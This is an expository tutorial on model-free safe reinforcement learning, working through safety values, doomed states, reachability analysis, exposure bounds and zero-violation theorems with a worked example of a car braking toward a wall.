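# Learning a safety constraint from experience without a model of the dangers

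## Safe reinforcement learning when the system's behavior is unknown

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the software that drives a robot, improves its behavior by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning adds the restriction that some outcomes, such as collisions, should happen rarely or never, both while the agent learns and afterwards. Engineers have good tools for this when they can write equations for how the system moves. Model-free methods don't use these equations, so the agent must learn which situations are dangerous from the outcomes of its own actions.

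A child may learn that a stove burns by touching it, but letting a robot hit every kind of obstacle once would do too much damage. Still, it seems that an agent cannot avoid failure entirely while learning what is dangerous. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, point out that model-free algorithms typically have to commit some violations before they learn to avoid them. They were arguing for a rival approach, but the point is hard to dispute. If no crash appears in the data and nobody supplies prior knowledge of the danger, nothing in the data distinguishes a wall from open road. The question is then how many failures the learning takes, and whether the agent can learn from a few crashes to avoid kinds it has not yet had.

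### States, actions and values

Suppose a car drives straight at a wall and cannot steer. Its *state* is its distance from the wall and its speed. The state needs both because it should contain everything about the past that helps predict what comes next, and a car 30 m from a wall may be parked or moving at 100 km/h. The *action* is the pedal command at each time step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as the distance covered.

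The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards over time. Most methods shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so a reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. The choice of γ matters for safety because it determines how much a future crash counts. At ten steps per second, the penalty for a crash two seconds away counts for about 12% of its size if γ = 0.9 and about 82% if γ = 0.99.

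A *value function* gives the discounted sum that the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. The version most useful for learning, usually written Q, also fixes the first action. For the best possible policy it satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from then on. One can solve the equation by starting from any guess and repeatedly using the right side to compute the next guess. Lee's (2026) lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, give the standard proof that the guesses converge to the true function. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

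Computing the expectation requires knowing how likely each next state is, which is the information a model provides. Q-learning avoids this by using one observed transition at a time. The agent takes action a in state s, observes reward r and next state s′, and moves its current estimate Q(s,a) a small way towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′). This update requires no knowledge of the dynamics, such as the car's braking strength, which is why *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) describes the tabular form as model-free.

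*Model-free* learning uses sampled transitions and outcomes, without receiving or fitting a model of how the system moves. The samples may come from a simulator, and the method is still model-free as long as the learner receives only the simulator's outputs, not its equations. A model-based method fits its own predictor from the data and can then use it to simulate crashes without physical damage, an advantage that model-free methods give up.

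The convergence proof covers only an exact update at every state. Robots have continuous states, so in practice a neural network replaces the table, and Lee notes that this approximation can change the convergence behavior.

### The car that has not crashed yet

The *failure set* contains the states that count as harmful in themselves. For the car, these are the states where it touches the wall. Somebody has to specify this set, but that is usually the easy part.

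Now suppose the car can brake at 5 m/s² and is moving at 20 m/s. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so 400/10 = 40 m. At 30 m from the wall, the car is intact and a damage sensor would detect nothing, but even if it brakes fully from that moment, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. This is a *doomed state*, one that is not yet a failure but from which no policy can avoid failure. The *safe set* is all the states that are neither failures nor doomed, i.e. those from which some policy can stay out of the failure set forever. Control theorists also call it the viability kernel.

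Two numbers make this precise. The *safety margin* of a state is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it, and here it can simply be the distance to the wall. The *safety value* is the worst margin that the agent will meet if it acts as safely as possible from that state on. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, write it as

$$V(s) = \sup_{\text{controls}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(s_t)$$

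where ℓ is the margin and the supremum runs over everything the controller could do. For the car, the safest behavior is full braking, so V works out to the distance minus the speed squared over 10. At 20 m/s and 60 m out, that is +20. At 30 m it is −10, since the car would have needed another 10 m. The margin at that moment is still a comfortable-looking +30.

Most of the subject's difficulty comes from that gap between margin and value. The agent coasts past the 40 m mark, brakes fully at 30 m half a second later, and crashes two seconds after that. At ten steps per second, the mistake came 25 steps before the crash, and the agent acted correctly for the last 20 of those steps. A learner that attributes the crash to the most recent action will conclude that braking causes crashes, while one that records only whether each state was a collision will wrongly label the 30 m state safe.

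Forbidding the agent to step into the failure set doesn't help either. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that a controller can obey that rule at every step until it reaches a state where no action obeys it. The car, for example, obeys the rule at 39 m and at 20 m, but later every available action breaks it. The constraint has to keep the agent in the safe set, which nobody has specified and which depends on unknown dynamics.

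Terminology varies between papers. States from which failure can no longer be avoided are "irrecoverable" in Thomas and colleagues and in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), which gives the example of a car doing 80 km/h one meter from the curb. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) calls them "dead-ends". In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) use "safe" for every state outside the failure set, so a robot that can no longer avoid falling but has not yet hit the floor is safe, though "unviable". They acknowledge that others use "safe" for what they call viable. A claim that an agent "stayed in the safe states" can therefore mean either that it never failed or that it never reached a state where failure was unavoidable.

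The definition also refers to the best available policy, and the agent's current policy may be much worse. Suppose that the agent has only learned to brake at half strength, 2.5 m/s². It needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, so its experience will suggest that 60 m is too short, although full braking would leave 20 m to spare. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* compares this to a poor driver who goes off the road a few times on narrow lanes, decides that narrow lanes are very dangerous, and stops exploring them. This error is at least on the cautious side, but it can still limit what the agent learns, because an agent that never goes back never collects the data that would correct it.

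Researchers make different assumptions about how long an unavoidable violation can take to occur. Thomas and colleagues assume a fixed number of steps within which every irrecoverable state leads to a violation. That seems reasonable for the car, where the time to a full stop (four seconds from 20 m/s) limits how far ahead one has to look. Sue and colleagues do not make this assumption. With random disturbances, requiring safety forever is too strong. Eisele and colleagues allow unbounded noise, so they require only a high probability of avoiding failure over a finite horizon.

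### Computing the safe set from equations

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is a classical way to find the safe set when the equations are known. It leads to a partial differential equation for the safety value, which can be solved approximately on a grid. For the car, the grid has 101 distances by 101 speeds, and each point's value starts as its own safety margin. For each point, we use the equations to find the next state under every pedal setting, look up the values there (interpolating between neighboring points), and keep the highest. If that is lower than the point's stored value, it replaces the stored value. We repeat this until nothing changes. The unsafe region grows backwards from the wall, first to the states one step before a crash, then to those two steps before, until it reaches the true boundary, up to the resolution of the grid.

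The car needs 101² = 10,201 points, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem called the *curse of dimensionality*. Lee calculates that four variables take more than 10⁸ points and six take more than 10¹², or several terabytes for a single copy of the value. A robot arm has at least two state variables per joint, a position and a velocity, so an arm with seven joints would need about 10²⁸ points.

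Sources differ slightly on how many state variables are practical. Hsu and colleagues put the limit at about five continuous variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), puts it at six, and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts it at typically fewer than six. The exact limit depends on how coarse a grid one will accept, but about five is a fair working figure. Even the simplified race car that Wang and colleagues use as a running example has five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate.

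Faster hardware has shortened these computations, but the grid still grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solves a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, where earlier users typically spent minutes to hours per case offline. A robot can now recompute its safe set when conditions change. But the grid has only 31 points per axis, about a million in total, and each extra variable multiplies the total by 31. Eight variables at the same coarse resolution would take about 850 billion points.

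Neural networks can replace the grid, which allows these methods to handle many more dimensions. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate value functions on benchmarks of up to 80 dimensions. Their framework still assumes that controls and disturbances enter the dynamics in affine form. Dropping the equations altogether is a separate step. In the works that Ganai and colleagues tabulate, the model-based entries reach at most 10 state dimensions, while the model-free ones range from 6 to 112, with some working from camera images. This suggests that scale and model-free learning have so far gone together, though I would not read too much into the top figure, which counts lidar readings.

 

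Wang and colleagues recommend the learned, model-free version of reachability for systems that an engineer can access only as a black box. Three families of methods work in roughly this setting:

- Reachability methods learn the safety value itself, using a Bellman equation that tracks the worst margin instead of a sum of rewards (with a discount added so that the learning converges).
- Constrained policy optimization treats harm as a cost separate from reward, and looks for the policy that earns the most reward while the expected total cost stays below a limit.
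- Learned barrier functions are nonnegative on a set of states and limit how fast the system may approach the edge of that set, which gives a test for accepting or replacing each action.

### What to ask about a learned constraint

Anyone deciding whether to trust one of these constraints should ask how many violations happened during training, where they happened, and how the method compares with model-based ones. A project can survive a thousand crashes in a simulator, where they take some computing time, but not on hardware. Eisele and colleagues, who fit a model and train their safety filter inside it, report at least a hundred times fewer training failures than established safe-learning baselines on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged robot walk. Two tasks are not many, but given a gap that large, anyone who proposes to learn from real failures instead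 should have to justify it.

Lee warns that a learned policy may fail when observations, contacts or dynamics differ substantially from those in training, and a learned safety value has the same weakness. If rain halves the car's braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the boundary of the safe set at 20 m/s moves from 40 m to 80 m. A function that learned the dry-road boundary perfectly would still classify the distances in between as safe, although the car could no longer stop in time. Varying the friction during training helps with the variations that the designer thought to include.

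Finally, approximation error matters even in familiar states. Suppose the learned value for the car is off by up to 5 m. An error of −5 m at 44 m makes the car brake a little early. An error of +5 m at 36 m produces a *false-safe state*, which the function labels safe but from which the car crashes. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, observe that the error in a learned value is not biased toward either sign, so rare obstacle layouts produce false-safe states without warning. Reward can make this worse, because a car that earns more reward by braking late will spend much of its time near the boundary, where a small error can change the label.

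Sue and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the system safe if it uses the exact value function, but they acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold for an imperfect one. To allow for error, they require a value somewhat above zero before the filter accepts an action. For the car, a threshold of 5 m would be enough if the error never exceeded 5 m anywhere the car might go, but that bound must hold even in states the agent may never have visited.

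## Deciding what the agent is told about danger and how many failures to allow

Before training, a designer has to decide what to tell the agent about danger. The usual options are below, and the designer can combine them.

| What the designer supplies | What the agent gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A yes/no damage signal | It can recognize a harm it has caused and avoid repeating it | Any warning before the first harm |
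| A graded safety margin | It can see danger approaching, such as a shrinking distance to a wall | Knowledge of which states are already doomed |
| A known safe starting policy | It has a way to collect data and a fallback when unsure | Knowledge of whether any other behavior is safe |
| Smoothness (a limit on how much danger can differ between similar states) | A good result in one state rules out harm in nearby states | A safe place to start |
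| A simulator | Failures cost computing time instead of hardware | Assurance that the real system behaves the same way |

A graded margin, such as a car's distance to the wall, already gives the agent partial knowledge of the danger. To provide it, the designer has to know that the car must avoid walls and fit a sensor that measures the distance to them. An agent with only a damage signal has to hit a wall to learn that walls matter, so it is unfair to compare its crash count with that of an agent that has a margin. The margin also covers only the dangers the designer thought of, so a wall sensor won't warn the car about a ditch.

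### Why some failures are unavoidable

Suppose a warehouse robot has never driven onto a certain ramp. In one possible world the ramp is a useful shortcut, and in another it collapses under the robot. The two worlds are otherwise identical, so everything the robot observes before trying the ramp has the same probability in both. The robot must therefore have the same probability p of eventually trying the ramp in both worlds, and it fails with probability p in the world where the ramp collapses. If p is zero, the robot never finds the shortcut in the other world.

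*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes an extreme version called the Heaven or Hell problem. One of two actions has unbounded reward, the other has unbounded loss, and the agent can do no better than guess which is which.

The argument rules out a guarantee of both safety and good performance for an agent that knows nothing about untried actions. It doesn't imply that every learning agent must crash, because a robot can always stay on its charger.

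Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a harsher result for agents that must become optimal. These agents cannot exclude any computable environment in advance, and their performance must converge to the best possible in whichever one they inhabit. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so unless something it can do yields near-maximal reward forever, every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to it. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. An engineer can avoid this result by accepting less than optimal performance or by ruling out some environments in advance, and most of the table's entries do the latter.

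### Which kinds of knowledge break the argument

A damage signal doesn't help with the ramp, since it arrives only after the collapse. A graded margin helps if the agent also knows how fast the margin can fall. Otherwise, an untried action might take it from +30 to below zero in one step. A car moving at 20 m/s covers 2 m in a tenth of a second, so at 30 m from the wall the agent can rule out a collision in the next step. But as the previous section showed, the car can no longer avoid hitting the wall eventually.

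Assuming that safety is smooth breaks the argument, because it rules out pairs of worlds that differ only at one isolated action. The usual form is a *Lipschitz* condition, under which the safety of two states may differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them.

Suppose the car's speed never exceeds 25 m/s, and an engineer tells the agent that, at a fixed distance from the wall, each extra 1 m/s lowers the safety value by at most 5 m. The agent doesn't know the braking strength. In a full-braking test from 60 m at 20 m/s, the car stops 20 m short of the wall, so the agent can conclude that the car would also stop in time from 60 m at any speed below 24 m/s. In a second test at just under 24 m/s, the car stops about 2.4 m short, which extends the range to about 24.48 m/s. The true limit is about 24.49 m/s, so the agent has nearly reached it without a crash. If the engineer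 had wrongly said 2 m instead of 5 m, the agent would have concluded from the first test that every speed up to 25 m/s was safe. At 25 m/s, the car needs 62.5 m to stop and would hit the wall.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this idea to noisy systems, with upper and lower confidence bounds on how dangerous each state is. The agent accepts a state once the upper bound is below the danger threshold and rejects it once the lower bound is above the threshold. The method must be given a Lipschitz constant and a starting set of states within which the controller can keep the system. The accepted region grows outwards from that set.

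A rough model of the system can also get exploration started. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), the prior knowledge is a set of possible next states for each action. When this knowledge is poor, the sets are large and the agent can prove only a small region safe. Data from that region shrink the sets, which enlarges the region, and this repeats until neither improves. Exploration may therefore stop before reaching the whole of the true safe set if data from inside the region cannot prove that the states beyond it are safe.

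Liaw and Plaut combine a smoothness assumption with the option to decline to act. In each round, their agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing task policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is beneficial at one familiar input, and its reward changes at a limited rate with distance from that input. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, the agent's total loss relative to the best choices grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If every input is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the agent again cannot distinguish a harmless policy from a disastrous one without trying it. The guarantee also weakens exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it would be of little use to a robot that sees through cameras.

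A known safe policy gives the robot an alternative to using the ramp, but no information about whether the ramp will hold. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent acts freely until it judges an action unsafe based on the uncertainty in its learned model, and then the safe policy takes over. Some of the actions it gives up this way are safe, so it learns more slowly.

The robot can collapse a simulated ramp any number of times, but this helps only if the real ramp is equally strong.

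An agent can also learn about danger from a human supervisor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. It assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, which is also a form of smoothness. Even with this assumption, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough for standard methods to learn, both the rate of asking and the extra risk relative to the mentor fall toward zero.

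### Dropping an action after its first harm

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) ask how much harm an agent must suffer if it has only the damage signal. They begin with a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem without states in which the agent repeatedly picks one action from a list. Each action a causes damage with an unknown probability μ_a, and the agent should find every action with μ_a above zero.

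Their rule is to drop an action permanently the first time it causes damage. The agent never drops a safe action, since a safe action never causes damage. An unsafe one survives for 1/μ_a tries on average, so the expected *exposure*, the number of times the agent picks an unsafe action whether or not harm follows, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{exposure}] \le \sum_{a \text{ unsafe}} \frac{1}{\mu_a}$$

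With three unsafe actions whose damage probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the bound is 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 risky tries, but damage occurs only three times, once per unsafe action. Without any link between the actions, no method could find all three with fewer occurrences of damage, since only damage can distinguish an unsafe action from a safe one.

The action with 1% risk accounts for 100 of the 112 tries. It has a 37% chance of causing no damage in its first 100 tries, so 100 tries without damage is weak evidence of safety. Danger is generally harder to estimate when failures are rarer. The count of harms also ignores their severity, since three harms may be three scratches or three destroyed robots.

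The agent also does not know when it has found every unsafe action. If three of the ten actions on the list are unsafe and the agent picks uniformly among those that remain, a second bound in the paper gives an expected total of at most about 1,270 tries to find all three. But computing this bound requires knowing how many unsafe actions there are and how small their damage probabilities can be.

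Some applications can tolerate occasional damage, and there it would be wasteful to drop an action after one bad outcome. Castellano and colleagues then use a sequential test. The designer chooses a tolerated damage rate μ, a slack ε and an error tolerance α. After k harms in n tries of an action, the agent computes

$$\Lambda = k \log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon} + (n-k)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu+\varepsilon}$$

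and drops the action once Λ reaches log(1/α). The quantity Λ measures how much better a damage rate of μ explains the results than a rate of μ − ε. With μ = 10%, ε = 5 percentage points and α = 5%, each harm adds 0.69, each clean try subtracts 0.05, and the threshold is 3.0. Five harms in a row are enough to drop an action, while about 13 clean tries cancel a single harm.

The expected number of tries before the agent drops an unsafe action is at most 1 + log(1/α)/kl(μ, μ−ε), where kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data distinguish the two rates. Here that is 146 tries, or about 15 harms for an action just above the limit. There are two ways to shorten the test:

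- Raising ε to 9 points cuts the bound to 22 tries, but the agent then has no guarantee of keeping actions with damage rates between 1% and 10%, although they are within the tolerated limit.
- Raising α to 20% cuts it to 79 tries, but the agent may wrongly drop an acceptable action with a probability of up to 20%.

### Tracing harm back to earlier actions

When actions have delayed consequences, the agent also needs to know which earlier action made the harm possible. Castellano and colleagues give each pair of a state and an action a barrier value B(s,a), which starts at 0 and becomes −∞ once the agent has evidence that the pair is unsafe. After taking action a in state s, seeing the damage signal d (0 or 1) and arriving in state s′, the agent updates

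$$B(s,a) \leftarrow B(s,a) + \log(1-d) + \max_{a'} B(s',a')$$

The agent marks the pair if damage occurred, because log(1 − 1) is −∞, or if every action in the next state already has the value −∞. Otherwise nothing changes, and marks are permanent.

After the car's first crash, the agent marks only the last pedal command before the impact. Once it has marked every command available in the state where it gave that command, it will also mark any command that leads to that state when it next tries one. The marks spread backwards from the wall, much as in the previous section's grid computation, but each step requires experience instead of equations.

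A pair is unsafe if no later policy can bring the probability of damage to exactly zero, so the marked pairs include more than those that lead to a doomed state. In sequential problems, exposure counts every step at which the agent takes an unsafe action. If the brakes have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, every command that sends the car toward the wall will eventually be marked. The rule suits systems where safe behavior has no residual risk.

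The learner repeatedly picks an unmarked pair at random and tries it. The expected number of samples until it has found all the unsafe pairs is at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log(|S||A|+1)$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. The lag L is the largest number of steps that the agent may have to wait before the damage from an unsafe action can show up. With 100 states, 4 actions, ρ = 0.1 and L = 5, the bound is about 144,000 samples, or 360 per pair.

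The same figure bounds the expected exposure, because exposure cannot exceed the number of samples. The agent can suffer far fewer harms, at most 400 in this example, because it marks each pair that causes damage and never tries it again. Castellano and colleagues call their sample bound loose, but unlike bounds for learning a near-optimal policy, it does not grow as the required accuracy gets finer or as γ approaches 1, because the agent only needs a yes/no answer about safety.

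The proof assumes a finite number of states and a learner that can query any pair at will. On a real road, that would include placing the car 5 m from the wall at 20 m/s, so in practice the learner needs a simulator.

The count is no longer finite when states are continuous. The agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so it learns nothing about the next state from marking one. The probability of reaching any particular state is also typically zero, so there is no positive ρ. A grid makes the count finite again, but large. The car's grid from the previous section has 10,201 points. With four pedal settings, ρ = 0.1 and a lag of 40 steps (the four seconds the car needs to stop from 20 m/s), the bound is about 178 million samples for a problem with two state variables.

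Castellano and colleagues also tested the learner on a simulated robot that steers around an obstacle in a square room. They divided each position axis into 21 cells and the heading and steering command into 8 values each, which gave 28,224 state-action pairs. The robot learned its barrier over two million episodes, each of which started in a random state and ended at the first collision or after 100 steps. A Q-learning agent that used the barrier then reached its goal safely in all 100 test runs at every stage of training they checked. An ordinary Q-learning agent did so in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes and again after 50,000. A physical robot could hardly withstand the two million episodes used to learn the barrier.

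### What zero violation means

Other theorems show that an agent given a known safe policy can learn with zero constraint violation. They use the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes reward while keeping the expected total cost of an episode below a limit τ. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls a policy strictly safe if its expected cost c⁰ is below τ, and considers two cases.

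If the agent knows a strictly safe policy and its cost, it first runs that policy to collect data. Once its estimates are good enough, it runs the policy with the highest reward under optimistic estimates, choosing only from policies whose cost would stay within the limit even under pessimistic estimates. With high probability, every policy it runs meets the limit. Its *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy, grows in proportion to √K over K episodes (up to logarithmic factors), so the average loss per episode goes to zero.

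Liu and colleagues prove that if a strictly safe policy exists but the agent doesn't know one, total violation stays below a constant, however long the agent trains. The constant's main term is H⁵|S|³|A|/(τ − c⁰)², where H is the number of steps per episode, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and a gap of 1 between τ and c⁰, this term is 4 × 10¹¹, ignoring constant factors and logarithms. An episode in this example can exceed the limit by at most 10, so the agent could exceed it by that much in every episode for tens of billions of episodes and still stay within the bound.

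*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to several rewards and several constraints at once, with limits on either the whole episode or single steps. It also requires the agent to know less. If the agent has a strictly safe policy but doesn't know its costs, it can run the policy for a while to estimate them, and violation remains zero. If it has no such policy, the total violation is again at most a constant.

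In these theorems, a violation means that the expected cost exceeds the limit, regardless of the harm that actually occurs. For example, the algorithm of Li and colleagues starts each episode by randomly choosing between the known safe policy and the one it is currently learning, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each costing at most 1, the limit is 1, and the safe policy costs nothing. In the first episode, the agent then runs the safe policy with probability 99% and takes uniformly random actions with probability 1%. Even if the random actions cost the full 100, the expected cost is 1, which is within the limit. A safe policy thus gets around the ramp argument by letting the agent try the ramp, as long as it does so rarely enough.

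One response is to set the limit to zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for this when harm is unacceptable, because a total of nonnegative costs has an expected value of zero only if harm almost surely never happens, while any positive limit permits some violations. But the theorems of Liu and of Li and their colleagues then no longer apply, because they require a policy with a cost strictly below the limit, and no cost is below zero. As the limit approaches zero, the gap τ − c⁰ in the denominators shrinks and the bounds go to infinity. So these theorems are useful for budgets such as wear or energy use, and much less useful for preventing a collision that must never happen.

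The algorithms in both papers also estimate transition probabilities, which makes them model-based. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2022) proves a zero-violation theorem for a model-free method that doesn't need a known safe policy. But it measures violation as an expected net total over the whole run, so good steps offset bad ones. The algorithm aims slightly above the required safety level and builds up a surplus that eventually covers its early shortfall. The theorem holds only for very long runs. With 100 states and 4 actions, even the most favorable values of the other constants require more than 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, or about seven million years at ten steps per second.

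*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) separates violation totals that let episodes below the cost limit cancel out episodes above it from totals that don't. Suppose the limit is 1 per episode and an agent alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 2. Its total violation is zero after every two episodes if cancellation is allowed, but grows by 1 every two episodes if it isn't. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that an agent may alternate like this forever under the measure that allows cancellation. A drone that left its track on every other flight would be unacceptable, even if it stayed well inside the track on the rest.

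*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) gives a violation bound proportional to √K log K over K episodes for model-free learning without cancellation. The average violation per episode falls toward zero, but the bound on the total grows more than tenfold for every hundredfold increase in episodes. All these results concern finite tables of states. Deep-learning methods that aim for zero violations in training replace the table with a network, so these bounds don't apply to them.

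### Three ways to count failures

Experimental papers mostly use simpler measures. *Violations summed over training* is the number of failures the agent causes while learning. The *cost rate* is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps. The *cost of the final policy* is the average cost of the policy the designer keeps, measured after learning ends.

Suppose two agents train for a million steps each, with a cost of 1 for each crash. A reckless agent crashes 900 times in its first 100,000 steps and never again. A cautious one has 100 crashes spread evenly over the run.

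| Measure | Reckless agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Violations summed over training | 900 | 100 |
| Cost rate | 0.0009 per step | 0.0001 per step |
| Cost of the final policy | 0 | 0.0001 per step |

If training happens in a simulator, the reckless agent is the better choice, since its crashes did no real damage and its final policy is safe. On hardware, it would have wrecked nine times as many cars as the cautious agent. The cost rate can also hide this difference. If the reckless agent trains for another nine million steps without crashing, its cost rate drops to 0.00009, below the cautious agent's, although it has still crashed 900 times.

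The phrase "zero violation" can refer to any of these measures. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), it describes the policy that the algorithm returns at the end, and the agent may violate the constraint during any of the learning episodes before that. The bound on the number of learning episodes is H²/ζ² times larger than for a policy that may exceed the limit slightly, where H is the number of steps per episode and ζ measures how much room the constraints leave. With 100 steps per episode and ζ = 1, the bound is 10,000 times larger.

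## Learning which states can still be kept safe

The theorems in the previous section measure danger by the total cost of an episode. A total suits wear or fuel use, but it can rank a crash above a cautious drive. Suppose one car spends 100 steps at 30 m from the wall and then one step 1 m inside it, while another stays 5 m away for all 101 steps. Adding up the safety margins gives 2,999 for the first car and 505 for the second, so the car that crashed scores better. Comparing each car's worst margin instead, −1 for the first and +5 for the second, correctly ranks the second car as safer.

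The designer could instead give a penalty of 1 for a collision and nothing for any other step. Without a task reward, this separates safe from doomed states in principle, because the lowest total penalty the agent can achieve is zero from a safe state and above zero from a doomed one. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a crash 100 steps away adds only 0.006 to the total, which a neural network can hardly distinguish from zero. The penalty also treats missing the wall by 1 cm the same as missing it by 30 m. With a task reward, the designer also has to find a penalty large enough that no reward makes a crash worthwhile.

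Hsu and colleagues compared the two kinds of objective by training agents to steer a simulated point past obstacles to a target. The agents that minimized a sum of penalties did reasonably well with a collision penalty of 1 but learned much more slowly with 0.1, and even the good ones often passed close to the obstacles. When the obstacles were thin, these agents failed to avoid them in the middle of the room. Agents with a worst-case objective succeeded from nearly every starting point where success was possible, and their objective had no penalty to tune. The comparison somewhat favors the worst-case objective, because the first test used γ = 0.9999 for that objective and 0.95 for the sum.

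### An equation with too many solutions

The safety value depends only on the worst margin the agent will meet if it acts as safely as possible. Write g(s) for the safety margin (ℓ in the first section) and s′ for the state that follows action a. The worst margin from now on is either the present one, which the agent can no longer change, or the worst one from the next state on, which depends on the action. So

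$$V(s) = \min\left\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\right\}$$

For the car at 30 m and 20 m/s, the margin is 30. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the car is at 28.025 m and 19.5 m/s, and its safety value is 28.025 − 19.5²/10 = −10. The smaller of 30 and −10 is −10, the value from the first section.

The grid computation in that section applied this equation repeatedly, starting from the margins, and reached the right answer, but other starting guesses may not. Suppose the lowest margin anywhere is −10 and the initial guess is −10 for every state. The right side of the equation is then the smaller of −10 and a margin that is at least −10, so every update returns −10. A car parked 30 m from the wall keeps the value −10, although its true value is +30, because the update estimates the car's future only from the value of the next state, where the car is still parked at 30 m and the value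 is still −10.

These false solutions all err toward caution. If a solution gives a state the value v, some action leads to another state with a value of at least v, and so on forever, and none of these states has a margin below v. The agent can therefore keep its margin at v or better, so the true value is at least v. But a solution is useless if it marks every state as one the agent can't keep safe.

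### A discount on the worst margin

The ordinary Bellman equation for rewards has only one solution because each update shrinks the error by the discount factor. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, showed that discounting can do the same for reachability. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, then applied the idea to reinforcement learning with the discounted safety Bellman equation:

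$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, g(s) + \gamma \min\left\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\right\}$$

Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and only the present margin counts. Otherwise, it continues and the original equation applies. The discounted value is therefore the expected worst margin the agent meets before the episode ends at a random time.

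This equation has only one solution because each update brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most D in any state. Their best next values also differ by at most D, and capping both at g(s) cannot widen the gap. The first term is the same for both guesses, so after one update they differ by at most γD. With γ = 0.9, the value of the parked car rises from −10 to 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × (−10) = −6, then to −2.4, and approaches +30 with further updates.

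A model-free agent can't look up s′ for every action, so it learns a value Q(s,a) for each pair of a state and an action. One update works as follows:

1. The agent measures g(s), takes action a and observes the next state s′.
2. It finds the highest current estimate among the actions available in s′.
3. If g(s) is lower than this estimate, it uses g(s) instead.
4. It multiplies the resulting number by γ and adds (1 − γ)g(s), which gives the target.
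5. It moves Q(s,a) a fraction α of the way toward the target.

In one line,

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[(1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\left\{g(s),\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right\} - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Like ordinary Q-learning, this update needs no model. But it uses the graded margin, so an agent with only a damage signal would have to use just two margin values, one for failure and one for everything else.

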